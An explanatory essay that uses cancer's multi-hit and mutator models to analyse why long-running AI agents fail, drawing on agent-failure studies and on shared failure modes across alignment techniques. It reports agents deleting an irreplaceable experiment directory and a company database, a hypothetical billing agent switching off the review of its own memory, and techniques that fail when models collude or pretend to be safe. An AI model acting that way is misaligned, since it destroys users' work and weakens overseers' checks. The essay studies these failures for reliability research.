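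Looking for deviations that recur across failures can identify the decisive ones only if the failures share a cause and engineers recognise the same deviation each time. If each failure had different decisive deviations, none of those deviations would recur. Engineers could group deviations into broader kinds, such as "skipped a check", much as biologists count different mutations in one gene together. But a kind broad enough to recur might include both decisive and harmless deviations.

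A deviation can also be common in failed runs without causing failure. Hard tasks make an agent more likely to fail and more likely to repeat commands, so repeated commands would be linked to failure even if they did no damage. Biologists use silent mutations to correct for this kind of problem, because a region of the genome that mutates quickly gains more silent mutations as well as more protein-changing ones.

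A "silent deviation" would have to arise in the same way as other deviations and be unable to affect the outcome. Biologists can use the genetic code to predict which mutations will leave a protein unchanged, but engineers have no comparable way to predict which deviations will leave an AI system's behaviour unchanged. Even a misspelt word in a memory file might change a language model's response, and misspellings probably have different causes from skipped tests. If engineers picked out deviations that look harmless, the baseline would depend on the judgement it was supposed to check.

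### Replaying a run with one deviation removed

Engineers can sometimes run the same case again with an AI system, which is not possible with a tumour. They would need a saved copy of the run's context, memory, permissions and files from some point before the failure. They would then continue one set of copies unchanged and another set with a single deviation removed. Both sets are necessary because a language model's output usually varies between runs, so a run that failed once might succeed the next time without any change. If the edited copies fail much less often than the unchanged ones, the deviation was decisive.

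For the billing system, the engineers could start just before it sent the first wrong refund and restore the missing rule about large payments. If 95 of 100 unchanged copies send the money and only two of the edited copies do, the missing rule was decisive. They could then put the deviation back and remove the administrator's password instead. The three views predict different results:

| Change to the saved state | One fault | Three hits | Drift |
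|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the most important deviation | prevents the failure | prevents the failure | little effect |
| Remove only the second most important | little effect | prevents the failure | little effect |
| Remove a random half of all deviations | prevents it about half the time | prevents it about seven times in eight | nearly always prevents or delays it |

The choice of starting point greatly affects how much running time a test needs. Suppose that two of three hits have occurred, that 400 hours remain, and that each hit occurs once in 10,000 hours on average, as before. About 3.9% of the unchanged copies would get the third hit and fail. With one of the first two hits removed, about 0.15% would fail. Two hundred copies of each kind would show a clear difference, with about eight failures against 0.3, but testing this one deviation would take 160,000 hours of running time.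 Starting from a state that already has all three hits needs far fewer copies, but it shows only what triggered the failure from that state, not how likely the earlier hits were.

Replay can also give the wrong answer. If two deviations each disable the same safeguard, removing either one changes nothing, and both look harmless. Engineers would have to remove them together to see the effect. Removing a deviation completely is also difficult, since an agent may have copied a bad note into ten other files. Replays also need a realistic environment where the agent can't do real damage, such as one with simulated customers and a payment system that moves no money.

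The cell-line experiments are the nearest biological counterpart, but they add a mutation instead of removing one. They show that a mutation can help certain cells grow, not that a particular patient's tumour needed it.

### First mistakes in 2,518 runs

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, used human readers instead of replay. They collected 2,518 runs on standard tests, of which 1,851 involved operating a computer through text commands, 565 fixing software and 102 analysing biological data. The runs averaged 10 to 33 steps, depending on the type of task, and the longest had 200, so they were much shorter than a deployment lasting weeks. The team released part of the collection as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

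Two readers independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. The figures below combine the readers' labels with whether the agent solved the task. The two approximate counts were calculated from the published totals.

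| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a marked mistake | 343 | about 780 |
| Runs with no marked mistake | about 810 | 588 |

After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs failed. The effect of a mistake varied widely between tasks, so this average doesn't by itself support the one-fault view. In software repair, agents solved the task in 72% of runs with a marked mistake, and the published percentages imply that they solved it in about 76% of runs without one, so a mistake made little difference. When operating a computer, they succeeded in only 19% of runs with a mistake, compared with about 50% of runs without one.

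Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software repair, a failing test or error message often exposes a mistake, while the computer tasks offer fewer such checks. This fits the multi-hit view fairly well, because in that view a mistake does little harm while a second safeguard still works. But nobody removed the tests to see whether the mistakes then made the task fail, and the two kinds of task differ in many other ways. Rahman and colleagues also present the recovery figures as showing a direction, not as firm estimates.

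About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually, which would support the drift view, but several hits could also explain them. A deviation that is harmless alone still leaves a path to success, so it wouldn't count as a mistake under their definition. If three such deviations together caused a failure, the readers could have marked every step as correct. Some of these runs may also have failed because the agent couldn't do the task or ran out of time.

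A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and computer tasks into 78 types, and judged whether each was original or followed from an earlier one. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only 35% of these were original. Mistakes in reasoning and memory were rarer, and about 70% of them were original. The share of mistakes that were original fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. A second language model agreed fairly well with the first on which mistakes were original, but poorly on their exact type.

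A raw count of deviations is a poor measure of the number of hits because it includes inherited mistakes. Runs with any mistakes had about six on average, of which roughly three were original. Three is a plausible number of hits, but the study didn't test whether correcting any one of the three would have saved the run.

Rahman and colleagues also asked six large language models to find the first mistake in failed runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in software repair, finding the exact step 26.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did best in the computer tasks, at 32.3%. On the much shorter science runs, GPT-5.5 reached 63.2%. The models often came close. In software repair, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 21.9% of the time but came within three steps 48.7% of the time. A small model trained on the readers' labels did better than the six large ones, and newer large models might too. A perfect score would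 mean only that a model agreed with the readers about the first mistake, which may not be a decisive one.

The labels also missed many unsafe actions, which is more worrying for serious failures. In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. The test still scored the run as solved. A review of all the runs flagged 65 unsafe actions, 75% of them irreversible, and the readers had marked 54% of the 65 as correct steps. Between 3 and 14 of the solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which language model reviewed them.

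This case, like that of the coding agent that deleted a company database, can be read as one fault or as several, because the loss also required a full disk, a missing backup and permission to delete the directory. If engineers replayed the run with a backup in place, the loss would not be permanent, but the agent might delete the directory just as often. Engineers therefore have to decide whether they are explaining the deletion or the permanent loss before they can say which deviations were decisive.

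### Gradual departure from the usual tools

Comparisons between failed and successful runs are more informative when the tasks are equally hard. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compares runs of the same model on the same task. It uses data from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. In 515 model-task pairs, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Neither the model's general ability nor the task's difficulty can explain why some of these runs succeeded and others failed.

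Lee counted a tool as usual for a task if it appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other families of models. A run's score was the number of usual tools it used, divided by the number of different tools that were either usual for the task or used in the run. If a task has three usual tools and an agent uses two of them plus one other, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. Across the 488 combinations with enough data, successful runs scored 0.060 higher than failed ones on average. The difference is statistically clear but small, and successful runs had the higher score in only about 60% of the combinations.

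The timing of the difference is more relevant to the three views. Lee measured it at five points in 454 of the combinations:

| Share of the run completed | Lead of successful runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

Up to the halfway point, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Neither the first tool an agent chose nor when it first used an unusual tool predicted success. Lee concludes that failed runs depart from the usual path gradually and that a single early mistake doesn't explain them.

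This is good evidence against the idea that most of these runs failed because the agent picked the wrong tool at the start, but weaker evidence that each run drifted. If every failed run took one wrong turn, some early and some late, the average difference would grow gradually even though no single run drifted. In the example Lee gives, a failed run matched a successful one for five steps, chose a different tool at the sixth, and then made 32 more calls to unusual tools without writing the required file. That looks like one wrong turn about a sixth of the way through.

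The score also doesn't reflect what an agent does with a tool. Refunds of $100 and $1,000 use the same payment tool, so an early error in the amount would leave the score unchanged until the agent began dealing with the consequences. An agent may also try unusual tools because it is already in trouble, in which case the late difference would be partly a result of failing. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved feature of a run could affect both its choice of tools and its success.

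The two studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to. In the failed computer runs in Rahman and colleagues' TRAVERSE, the median first mistake came at step 7, while the median run had 24 steps. Such an early mistake might not lead to a visible change of tools until much later. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a similar delay in their records of failed runs.

Neither study shows that a failure needed several separate hits. Rahman and colleagues marked where each run first went wrong, which they acknowledge simplifies failures with several causes. Lee measured each run's total departure from the usual tools, which can't distinguish three decisive departures from thirty trivial ones.

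Lee proposes an experiment that comes closer to answering this question. Researchers would copy a run three-quarters of the way through, let one copy continue, and steer the other back towards the usual tools, to test whether the accumulated departure from those tools causes failure. To test for several hits, they would need more copies, each with one deviation removed and the others left in place.

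## Whether deviations occur independently of one another

The earlier estimate of 8.6 failures in 10,000 runs assumes that the three decisive deviations arise independently. That assumption fails if one deviation makes the next more likely, or if a single cause produces several at once.

### Mutations that raise the mutation rate

Cancer researchers have argued for about fifty years over whether some mutations make others more likely. The idea goes back to an essay by Loeb, Springgate and Battula (1974), *Errors in DNA replication as a basis of malignant changes*. Loeb (2011) sets out this mutator hypothesis in *Human cancers express mutator phenotypes*, arguing that normal cells mutate too rarely to produce the large numbers of mutations in tumours, so a developing cancer must acquire a higher mutation rate.

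The clearest examples involve mismatch repair, a system of proteins that corrects wrongly paired letters after a cell has copied its DNA. In tumour cells that have lost it, certain short repeated sequences mutate at least 100 times as fast as usual. The loss doesn't make the cell divide faster, but some of the uncorrected mistakes may be drivers.

A higher mutation rate matters more when a cancer needs more hits. Suppose a repair defect makes every later hit 100 times as likely. A cancer that needs one further hit becomes 100 times as likely, but one that needs three becomes a million times as likely (100 × 100 × 100). If we ignore the time the defect takes to arise, most cancers that need three further hits will arise through the defect if more than one cell line in a million acquires it. For cancers that need only one, more than one cell line in 100 would have to acquire it. Loeb therefore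 thinks that inherited retinoblastoma may not need a mutator, but that cancers requiring three or more drivers may need one.

Loeb's laboratory counted random mutations in tumours and in the normal tissue beside them. The normal tissue had fewer than one mutation per 100 million DNA letters, while the first six tumours averaged 205 per 100 million. Experiments on mice also support the hypothesis. Mice whose DNA-copying enzymes could not proofread developed many tumours, but only if both copies of the gene were faulty.

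A high mutation count in a finished tumour doesn't show that the mutation rate rose early enough to help cause the tumour. In the model described in *Modelling the evolution of genetic instability during tumour progression*, cells with one driver mutation multiply, so cancer arises in a reasonable time at the normal mutation rate. A higher rate only speeds it up. Researchers have searched many tumours for mutations that would raise the rate and found them in only a few, according to *Genomic Instability and Carcinogenesis*. Loeb replies that a cell may have several weak mutator mutations, which ordinary sequencing would miss.

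The two sides also disagree about how many mutations are due to age. *Exploring the implications of distinct mutational signatures and mutation rates* reports that at most a quarter of the mutations in cancer genomes show any link with age or normal ageing processes. That is hard to reconcile with Vogelstein and colleagues' estimate that, in self-renewing tissues, more than half of a tumour's mutations arose before the tumour did. Mutators exist and speed up some cancers, but it is still unclear whether most cancers need one.

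An AI deployment could have a similar weakness. Suppose the billing company runs a weekly review that deletes wrong notes from the system's memory, and the system changes a setting that stops the review. No payment goes wrong as a result, but every later mistake in the memory stays. The changed setting would count as a decisive deviation even though it isn't one of the three hits, because the failure would have been much less likely without it.

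The next table shows how much this kind of dependence could matter. It uses the same invented rate of 0.0001 per hour for each of three deviations, but assumes that whichever occurs first raises the rates of the other two.

| Rates of the other two after the first deviation | Failures in 10,000 runs of 1,000 hours | Failures in 20,000 runs of 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 8.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 times as high | about 460 | about 170 |
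| 100 times as high | about 2,250 | about 1,990 |

Halving the length of the runs prevents almost three quarters of the failures if the rates are unchanged. It prevents only about a tenth if the rates are 100 times as high, because most runs that get one deviation then soon get the other two. At the higher rates, shortening the runs has almost the same effect as it would if one deviation were enough to cause the failure, although all three are still required.

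### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's mistakes make further mistakes more likely. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

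Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so a single early mistake would not make every later turn count as an error. Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these explanations, they replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

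When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. The largest models, with more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

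This is direct evidence against independence because the researchers planted the errors. Task difficulty can cause both early and late mistakes, but it can't explain why the same model does worse on the same task after the researchers add errors to its history.

The effect was largely absent in reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before each answer. Qwen3 models with this feature switched on lost little or no accuracy at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards for correct answers may make a model less likely to continue a pattern. They also noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step or to check their earlier work did not remove the effect. Showing them only the most recent turns helped considerably, but that works only when a task doesn't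 depend on anything older.

Reasoning models are less well protected from a mistake when they have to read it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with a wrong solution and told them to check that solution before writing their own. The problems were ones that strong open models solved only some of the time. The wrong solution lowered most open models' accuracy on the mathematics problems by 10 to 20 percentage points. On problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, gpt-oss-20b fell from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 fell only from 89% to 88%. GPT-5's largest drop on any of the four contests was about six points.

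Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle, their new answers still resembled the wrong one more than their answers did when they had not seen it. Some models recovered when they worked out for themselves that the solution was wrong, and occasionally they did better than when they were given no solution. An error that a system recognises can therefore make the next one less likely.

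An agent that runs for weeks is probably closer to the situation in *Contextual Drag* than to the running sum. It keeps notes to read later, so it can't avoid its earlier mistakes by ignoring what it wrote. The small drops for GPT-5 suggest that stronger models may be affected much less, though the tests used mathematics problems with a single planted mistake, not weeks of accumulated notes.

The number of mistakes also matters. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, repeated a wrong answer in the history between one and five times before asking the same question again. In three small open models, one repetition lowered average performance across six tests by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also did much worse at geometry and programming after seeing wrong answers.

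Nam and colleagues found that after ten repetitions, at least three quarters of the wrong answers from seven open models were the planted one. This weakens the link to multi-hit failures, which need several different deviations. Skipping the same test forty times because of one note counts as only one hit. The running sum is also just one kind of task with one kind of error. None of these experiments shows that skipping a test makes a system more likely to misuse a password.

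Data from more realistic tasks are suggestive but harder to interpret. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the one before it was wrong. But some of those mistakes followed from the earlier one, and a hard task would produce clusters of mistakes even if no mistake caused another. Sinha and colleagues read published notes on failed agent runs and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They based this estimate on descriptions of the failures and did not test it by planting errors.

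### A counter that fails only when extra text appears

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) shows that later errors do not always come from earlier ones. Serval had a small model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, process 400 records in a row. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code, add two numbers, and say whether the code had appeared before. Serval scored these four parts separately.

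The counter made no errors in 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the counter failed in all 20 runs. In one set of runs, 5,072 of the 8,000 counts were wrong. The first wrong count in each run can't have been caused by an earlier one. The model's accuracy in copying and adding changed little, if at all, so the extra text did not make it worse at everything.

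In another test, Serval made one count in the model's history ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model carried on from the wrong number and never corrected it. Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, it made no new mistakes, because it added one correctly each time. The deviation lasted but did not lead to others, so this result is compatible with the independent version of the multi-hit view, which assumes that deviations last.

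Repeating the correct count before every record fixed the problem within two steps in all 20 runs. These reminders also prevented counter errors when the irrelevant text was present. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. It restored the count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, and 4 of those later went wrong again.

Serval also found that the model became worse at recognising repeated codes late in a run, even when it had made no earlier mistake of any kind. On one machine, it made 3 such errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 steps afterwards. These are small numbers, and the late steps were harder because some of the repeated codes had first appeared up to 300 steps earlier. Still, the result shows that a rising error rate alone is not enough to establish self-conditioning. Serval tested one small model on one artificial task, and a reasoning model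 might do better.

### Safeguards with the same weaknesses

A single cause can also produce several deviations at once. Loeb mentions evidence of something similar in some tumours, where one catastrophic event can rearrange a chromosome in many places. A cell may therefore acquire several changes together instead of one by one over the years.

In AI systems, the most obvious shared cause is the model itself. If a company uses one copy of a model to prepare payments and another to check them, both have the same weights, so an invoice that misleads the first may well mislead the second. The forged minutes in the vending machine case deceived both the shopkeeper agent and its chief executive. Different instructions can make two copies behave differently, but they don't reliably remove a weakness that comes from training.

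Different safety techniques can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai, whose calculation with ten techniques assumed independence, go on to ask how realistic that assumption is. They examine seven ways of making AI systems safe and seven "failure modes", by which they mean conditions in which a technique has a real chance of not working. The conditions are:

- developers are unwilling to accept the technique's cost;
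- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps;
- models learn early in training to pretend to be safe;
- AI systems collude with one another;
- training on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in many other areas;
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- models behave well in training but apply what they learned dangerously elsewhere.

| Technique | How it works | Failure modes, out of seven |
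|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | people rate a model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | a model does the rating, using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | two models argue, and a person picks the winner | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | engineers find and change the internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
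| Iterated amplification | a person splits tasks among weaker AI systems, which then learn from the combined result | 2 |
| Scientist AI | a system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six failure modes, and human feedback shares five of them, so combining the three gives less protection than the number of techniques suggests. These three are also the cheapest to add to current training methods. The two techniques at the bottom of the table have few failure modes, but Dung and Mai consider them too expensive for most companies to adopt willingly. Every technique except Scientist AI is vulnerable to dangerous generalisation from training.

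These counts are the judgements of two researchers, who call their analysis exploratory. They are also less favourable to iterated amplification in their discussion than in the table, writing that it may be prone to deception and collusion. Two techniques can also share a failure mode without failing in the same cases. For example, both might work less well after a sudden jump in ability but miss different dangerous actions. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that the techniques fail independently, but it can't show how often they would fail together.

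Most of these techniques act before deployment, so a flaw they leave in the weights is present in every copy of the model, much as the inherited mutation in retinoblastoma is present in every cell. The flaw could be worse than the mutation if it weakened several safeguards at once, because the mutation supplies only one of the two hits.

Inherited faults can also raise the rate of later hits. People with Lynch syndrome inherit a defect in one copy of a mismatch repair gene. They don't usually have the hundreds or thousands of polyps found in familial adenomatous polyposis, which involves an inherited *APC* mutation, but their adenomas tend to become malignant faster. A model could likewise start every run without any of the required hits and still acquire them unusually quickly, for example because it seldom corrects its own notes.

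### Three safeguards and one shared cause

Even a rare shared cause can account for nearly all joint failures. Suppose a payment goes wrong only if all three safeguards fail, and each fails once in 1,000 cases. If they fail independently, all three fail once in a billion cases (0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001).

Now suppose that 1% of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that disables all three. Each safeguard still fails once in 1,000 cases, but all three now fail together about once in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.01), which is 10,000 times as often as if they failed independently. A company that measured each safeguard separately would find the same failure rate in both situations and could badly underestimate its risk.

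Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too. If one of the three were replaced with a safeguard that fails ten times as often, once in 100 cases, but is immune to the shared cause, all three would fail together in about one in nine million cases. For this reason, Dung and Mai advise favouring techniques that have different weaknesses from the others, even when they are less reliable on their own.

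The 1% is invented, and the share for a real set of safeguards could be much higher or lower. A company could estimate it without waiting for a disaster by checking, each time one safeguard failed, whether the others would have failed on the same case. If the share were 1%, the company would need to examine about 300 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that affected all three safeguards. At one failure per 1,000 cases, that would take about 300,000 cases, far fewer than a billion.

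### When several hits behave like one

The more the deviations depend on one another, the closer the multi-hit model comes to one in which a single fault is enough. If one event disables all three safeguards, that event alone is enough to cause the failure, and shorter runs don't help. If one deviation only raises the rates of the others, the result falls between that case and full independence, as in the table of run lengths.

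The two views still differ. Suppose engineers replay a failure in which one forged document disabled three safeguards. Removing the document would prevent the failure, but so would restoring any one of the safeguards. The engineers would therefore count several hits from the replay, but only one from the timing of failures across many runs. Both counts would be correct, because the timing depends on how many separate events have to happen, while the replay result depends on how many safeguards have to be down.

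Companies could look for dependence in their ordinary records. In the example with independent deviations, any two of the three should occur together in about 91 of the 10,000 runs. If they occurred together in 500, independence would be a poor assumption. But the excess alone would not show whether one deviation led to the other, one cause produced both, or some runs were harder. To test whether one deviation leads to the other, engineers could plant the first in half of a set of identical runs, as Sinha and colleagues did with wrong totals, and count how often the second appears in each half.

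## Natural selection in tumours and what corresponds to it in AI systems

When one deviation makes another more likely, a run can accumulate several hits faster than it would if they were independent. Natural selection has a similar effect in tumours. A cell with a driver mutation leaves more descendants than its neighbours, so there are more cells in which the next mutation can occur. Most deployed AI systems have no equivalent of this selection, which is probably the biggest gap in the comparison with cancer.

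### How a growing clone speeds up the next hit

*The Clonal Evolution of Tumor Cell Populations* (Nowell, 1976) set out what became the standard account of how tumours evolve. A change in one normal cell lets it partly escape the controls on growth, and its descendants form a clone. Further mutations arise as the clone grows. Nearly all the new variants die out, because the change upsets their metabolism or the immune system destroys them. Occasionally a variant grows faster than the rest of the tumour, and its descendants dominate the tumour until a fitter variant appears.

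Some of the evidence came from women's X chromosomes. Early in development, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes, and its descendants keep the same one switched off, so normal tissue is a mixture of cells that use one X and cells that use the other. In a tumour, all the cells typically use the same X, which suggests that they descend from one cell. For the later steps, Nowell pointed to a form of leukaemia in which 85% to 90% of typical cases have the same abnormal chromosome. When the disease enters its final phase, a new dominant group of cells often appears, with additional chromosome changes. Nowell acknowledged that this correlation does not prove that the changes make the disease worse.

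*Accumulation of driver and passenger mutations during tumor progression* (Bozic, Antal and colleagues, 2010) estimates that a tumour cell has about a 3.4 in 100,000 chance of producing a daughter with a new driver each time it divides. It also estimates that each driver adds about 0.4% to a clone's growth per round of division. Cells in colorectal tumours divide about once every four days, so a clone with one driver grows by about 0.4% in that time.

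With such a small advantage, most new drivers die out by chance. A new cell with *k* drivers has a probability of about 2*ks* of founding a lasting lineage, where *s* is the advantage per driver. That is 0.8% for a cell with one driver and 1.6% for a cell with two. In *Population genetics meets cancer genomics*, a commentary on the work, Regoes puts the share of new drivers that die out at more than 99%.

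The table shows why the size of the clone matters. It compares a single cell that has one driver, and never has more than one living descendant, with a clone of a million cells that each have one driver.

| | One cell | Clone of a million cells |
|---|---|---|
| New drivers every four days | 0.000034 | 34 |
| Average wait for the next driver | about 320 years | about 3 hours |
| Average wait for one whose descendants survive | about 20,000 years | about a week |

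The mutation rate is the same in both columns, but a second hit that would almost never occur in a single line of cells becomes almost certain once the cells carrying the first hit have multiplied enough.

In a real tumour the clone keeps growing, and Bozic and colleagues derived a formula for the average wait between the first lasting cell with *k* drivers and the first with *k* + 1. If *T* is the time between divisions and *u* is the chance of a new driver per division, the wait is roughly (*T* / *ks*) × ln(2*ks* / *u*). With the colorectal figures, the second driver takes about 15 years, the third another eight and the fourth another six. The waits get shorter because each new clone grows faster than the last. The second driver usually arrives when the clone has only some tens of thousands of cells, well before it reaches a million.

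The same rates can lead to very different outcomes. In one simulated patient, the second driver appeared only after 20 years, when the tumour still weighed micrograms. In another it appeared within five years, and by 25 years the tumour weighed hundreds of grams.

### How certain the 0.4% is

Bozic and colleagues estimated the 0.4% growth advantage indirectly from passenger mutations, which build up at a steady rate however fast the clone grows. The number of passengers a tumour gains for each driver therefore indicates how long that driver took to appear, which depends on the growth advantage. The method gave 0.40% for 14 brain tumours and 0.41% for nine pancreatic cancers.

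They then tested the figure on people with familial adenomatous polyposis. Their model predicted that patients entering one clinical study would be 25 years old on average and have 35 polyps with a mean diameter of 3.1 mm. The actual patients were 24 on average and had 41 polyps with a mean diameter of 3.2 mm. Halving the advantage in the model raised the predicted average age to 38, and doubling it lowered the age to 14. The model did worse on a second study, of younger patients, who developed an average of 6.7 new polyps when it had predicted 1.5.

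Other models give different values for the advantage of a driver mutation. *Genetic progression and the waiting time to cancer* (Beerenwinkel, Antal and colleagues, 2007) found that an advantage of about 1% per mutation could explain the mutations in tumours without a raised mutation rate. In the simulations by Tilk and colleagues, which include passengers that slow the cell down, each driver has an average benefit of about 19%. Regoes also notes that Bozic and colleagues assumed that drivers don't affect one another, which is unlikely. The exact advantage is therefore very uncertain, but all of these models need some advantage to explain the number of drivers in tumours.

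### Drivers in healthy skin and oesophagus

Driver mutations are common in normal skin, although the simplest version of this account implies that they should be rare outside tumours. In *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations in normal human skin*, Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015) sequenced 74 cancer genes in 234 small samples of eyelid skin from four people aged 55 to 73. The skin looked normal under the microscope, but 18% to 32% of its cells carried a driver mutation. Five square centimetres of it contained more mutations in the gene *NOTCH1* than researchers had found in over 5,000 sequenced cancers.

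This skin seems to stay healthy partly because its cells have few drivers. The normal cells had an average of 0.27 drivers in the sequenced genes, compared with about 2.7 in a squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. That fits the multi-hit model well, although a few of the healthy clones had two or three drivers.

The clones also stop growing. Those with a *NOTCH1* driver covered 0.23 square millimetres on average, compared with 0.15 for clones with only a silent mutation. The *NOTCH1* clones must have grown quickly at first and then slowed down, perhaps because neighbouring cells confined them. A driver therefore does not automatically produce the clone of a million cells in the table.

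*Homeostasis limits keratinocyte evolution* (Schenck, Kim and colleagues, 2022) questions how much of this is due to selection. In its computer model of skin, many mutations are widespread only because they arose early in life. This could explain why clones with driver mutations are only slightly larger than other clones. It doesn't easily explain why protein-changing mutations in driver genes are so much more common than silent ones, because an early start would help both equally.

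*Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age* (Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues, 2018) examined 844 oesophagus samples from nine organ donors. *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025) used a more sensitive method on mouth swabs from 1,042 volunteers and found about 62,000 driver mutations. The table compares how often two genes are mutated in normal tissue and in cancers of the same region.

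| Tissue | Gene | Normal cells with a mutation | Cancers with a mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesophagus | *NOTCH1* | 25–42% | about 10% |
| Oesophagus | *TP53* | 5–10% | over 90% |
| Mouth, ages 65 to 85 | *NOTCH1* | about 10% | 16% |
| Mouth, ages 65 to 85 | *TP53* | about 3% | 69% |

In the oesophagus, *NOTCH1* mutations spread by far the most, yet cancers seem more likely to start in cells without them. *TP53* mutations spread less but are far more dangerous. Lawson and colleagues likewise conclude that *NOTCH1* clones in the mouth are probably benign, about as likely to become cancerous as unmutated cells. The mutations that selection favours most therefore need not be the ones that cause cancer.

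A mutation's effect also depends on when it occurs. *Genetic evolution of keratinocytes to cutaneous squamous cell carcinoma* reports that mutations in *CDKN2A* and *ARID2* are rare in normal skin but common in skin cancer. They apparently help a cell only after it has acquired other changes, so the same mutation can be a passenger at one stage and a driver at a later one.

### Tumours that need no new mutation

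If healthy tissue already contains cells with driver mutations, something other than a new mutation may start a tumour, which researchers call promotion. In *Lung adenocarcinoma promotion by air pollutants*, Hill, Lim and colleagues (2023) found that lung cancers with a driver mutation in *EGFR*, which often occur in people who have never smoked, were more common in areas of England, South Korea and Taiwan with more fine-particle pollution.

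Regional comparisons like this can't establish a cause, so the team also switched on a mutated *EGFR* gene in a few lung cells of mice and then exposed some of the mice to fine particles for three weeks. Ten weeks after the gene was switched on, the exposed mice had more early growths, and a higher dose produced more of them. Their tumours had no more mutations than those of unexposed mice. The particles had drawn immune cells into the lung, and these cells released interleukin-1β, an inflammatory signal that pushed the mutated cells into a state in which they multiplied more readily. An antibody against the signal reduced the number of tumours.

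This can happen in people only if the mutated cells are already there. Hill and colleagues found *EGFR* driver mutations in 54 of 295 samples of non-cancerous lung tissue, and estimated that about one lung cell in 554,500 has such a mutation. People with more dark pollution deposits in their lungs were no more likely to have these cells, but when they did, the cells made up a larger share of the tissue.

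Pollution may do both. *Roles of Cellular Neighborhoods in Lung Cancer*, a review, cites research that found more mutations in lung cancers from more polluted places. The mice were exposed for only a few weeks, which may have been too short for extra mutations to show.

Something like promotion could happen in an AI system without any reproduction. A change in the system's surroundings could turn existing deviations into a failure without adding a new one. The billing system might keep all three of its deviations for months while it handles a few small refunds a week. If the company then recalled a product and refunds rose twentyfold, the risk would rise too, but an engineer who compared the system's memory before and after the recall would find no new deviation.

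### Three conditions for selection

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that their descendants resemble them, and that some kinds leave more descendants because of their differences. Tumour cells meet all three conditions, but separate runs of an AI model with fixed weights fully meet only the first.

| Condition | Tumour cells | Runs of a model with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | mutations make cells differ | deviations make runs differ |
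| Inheritance | each daughter cell receives a copy of the DNA, mutations included | a run carries its own state forward, but the next run starts clean |
| Unequal reproduction | cells with a driver leave more descendants | runs leave no descendants, and the amount of work decides how many there are |

If the billing system's note about the failing test exists only in the model's context, it disappears when the session ends. If it is saved in a memory file, it lasts but doesn't multiply.

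A harmful deviation also has no advantage over a harmless one, and the same is true of mutations. But selection in a tumour favours growth, which is a large part of the damage, so it pushes cells towards the disease. No comparable process pushes a billing system towards paying out the wrong refunds.

### What the comparison loses, and what it keeps

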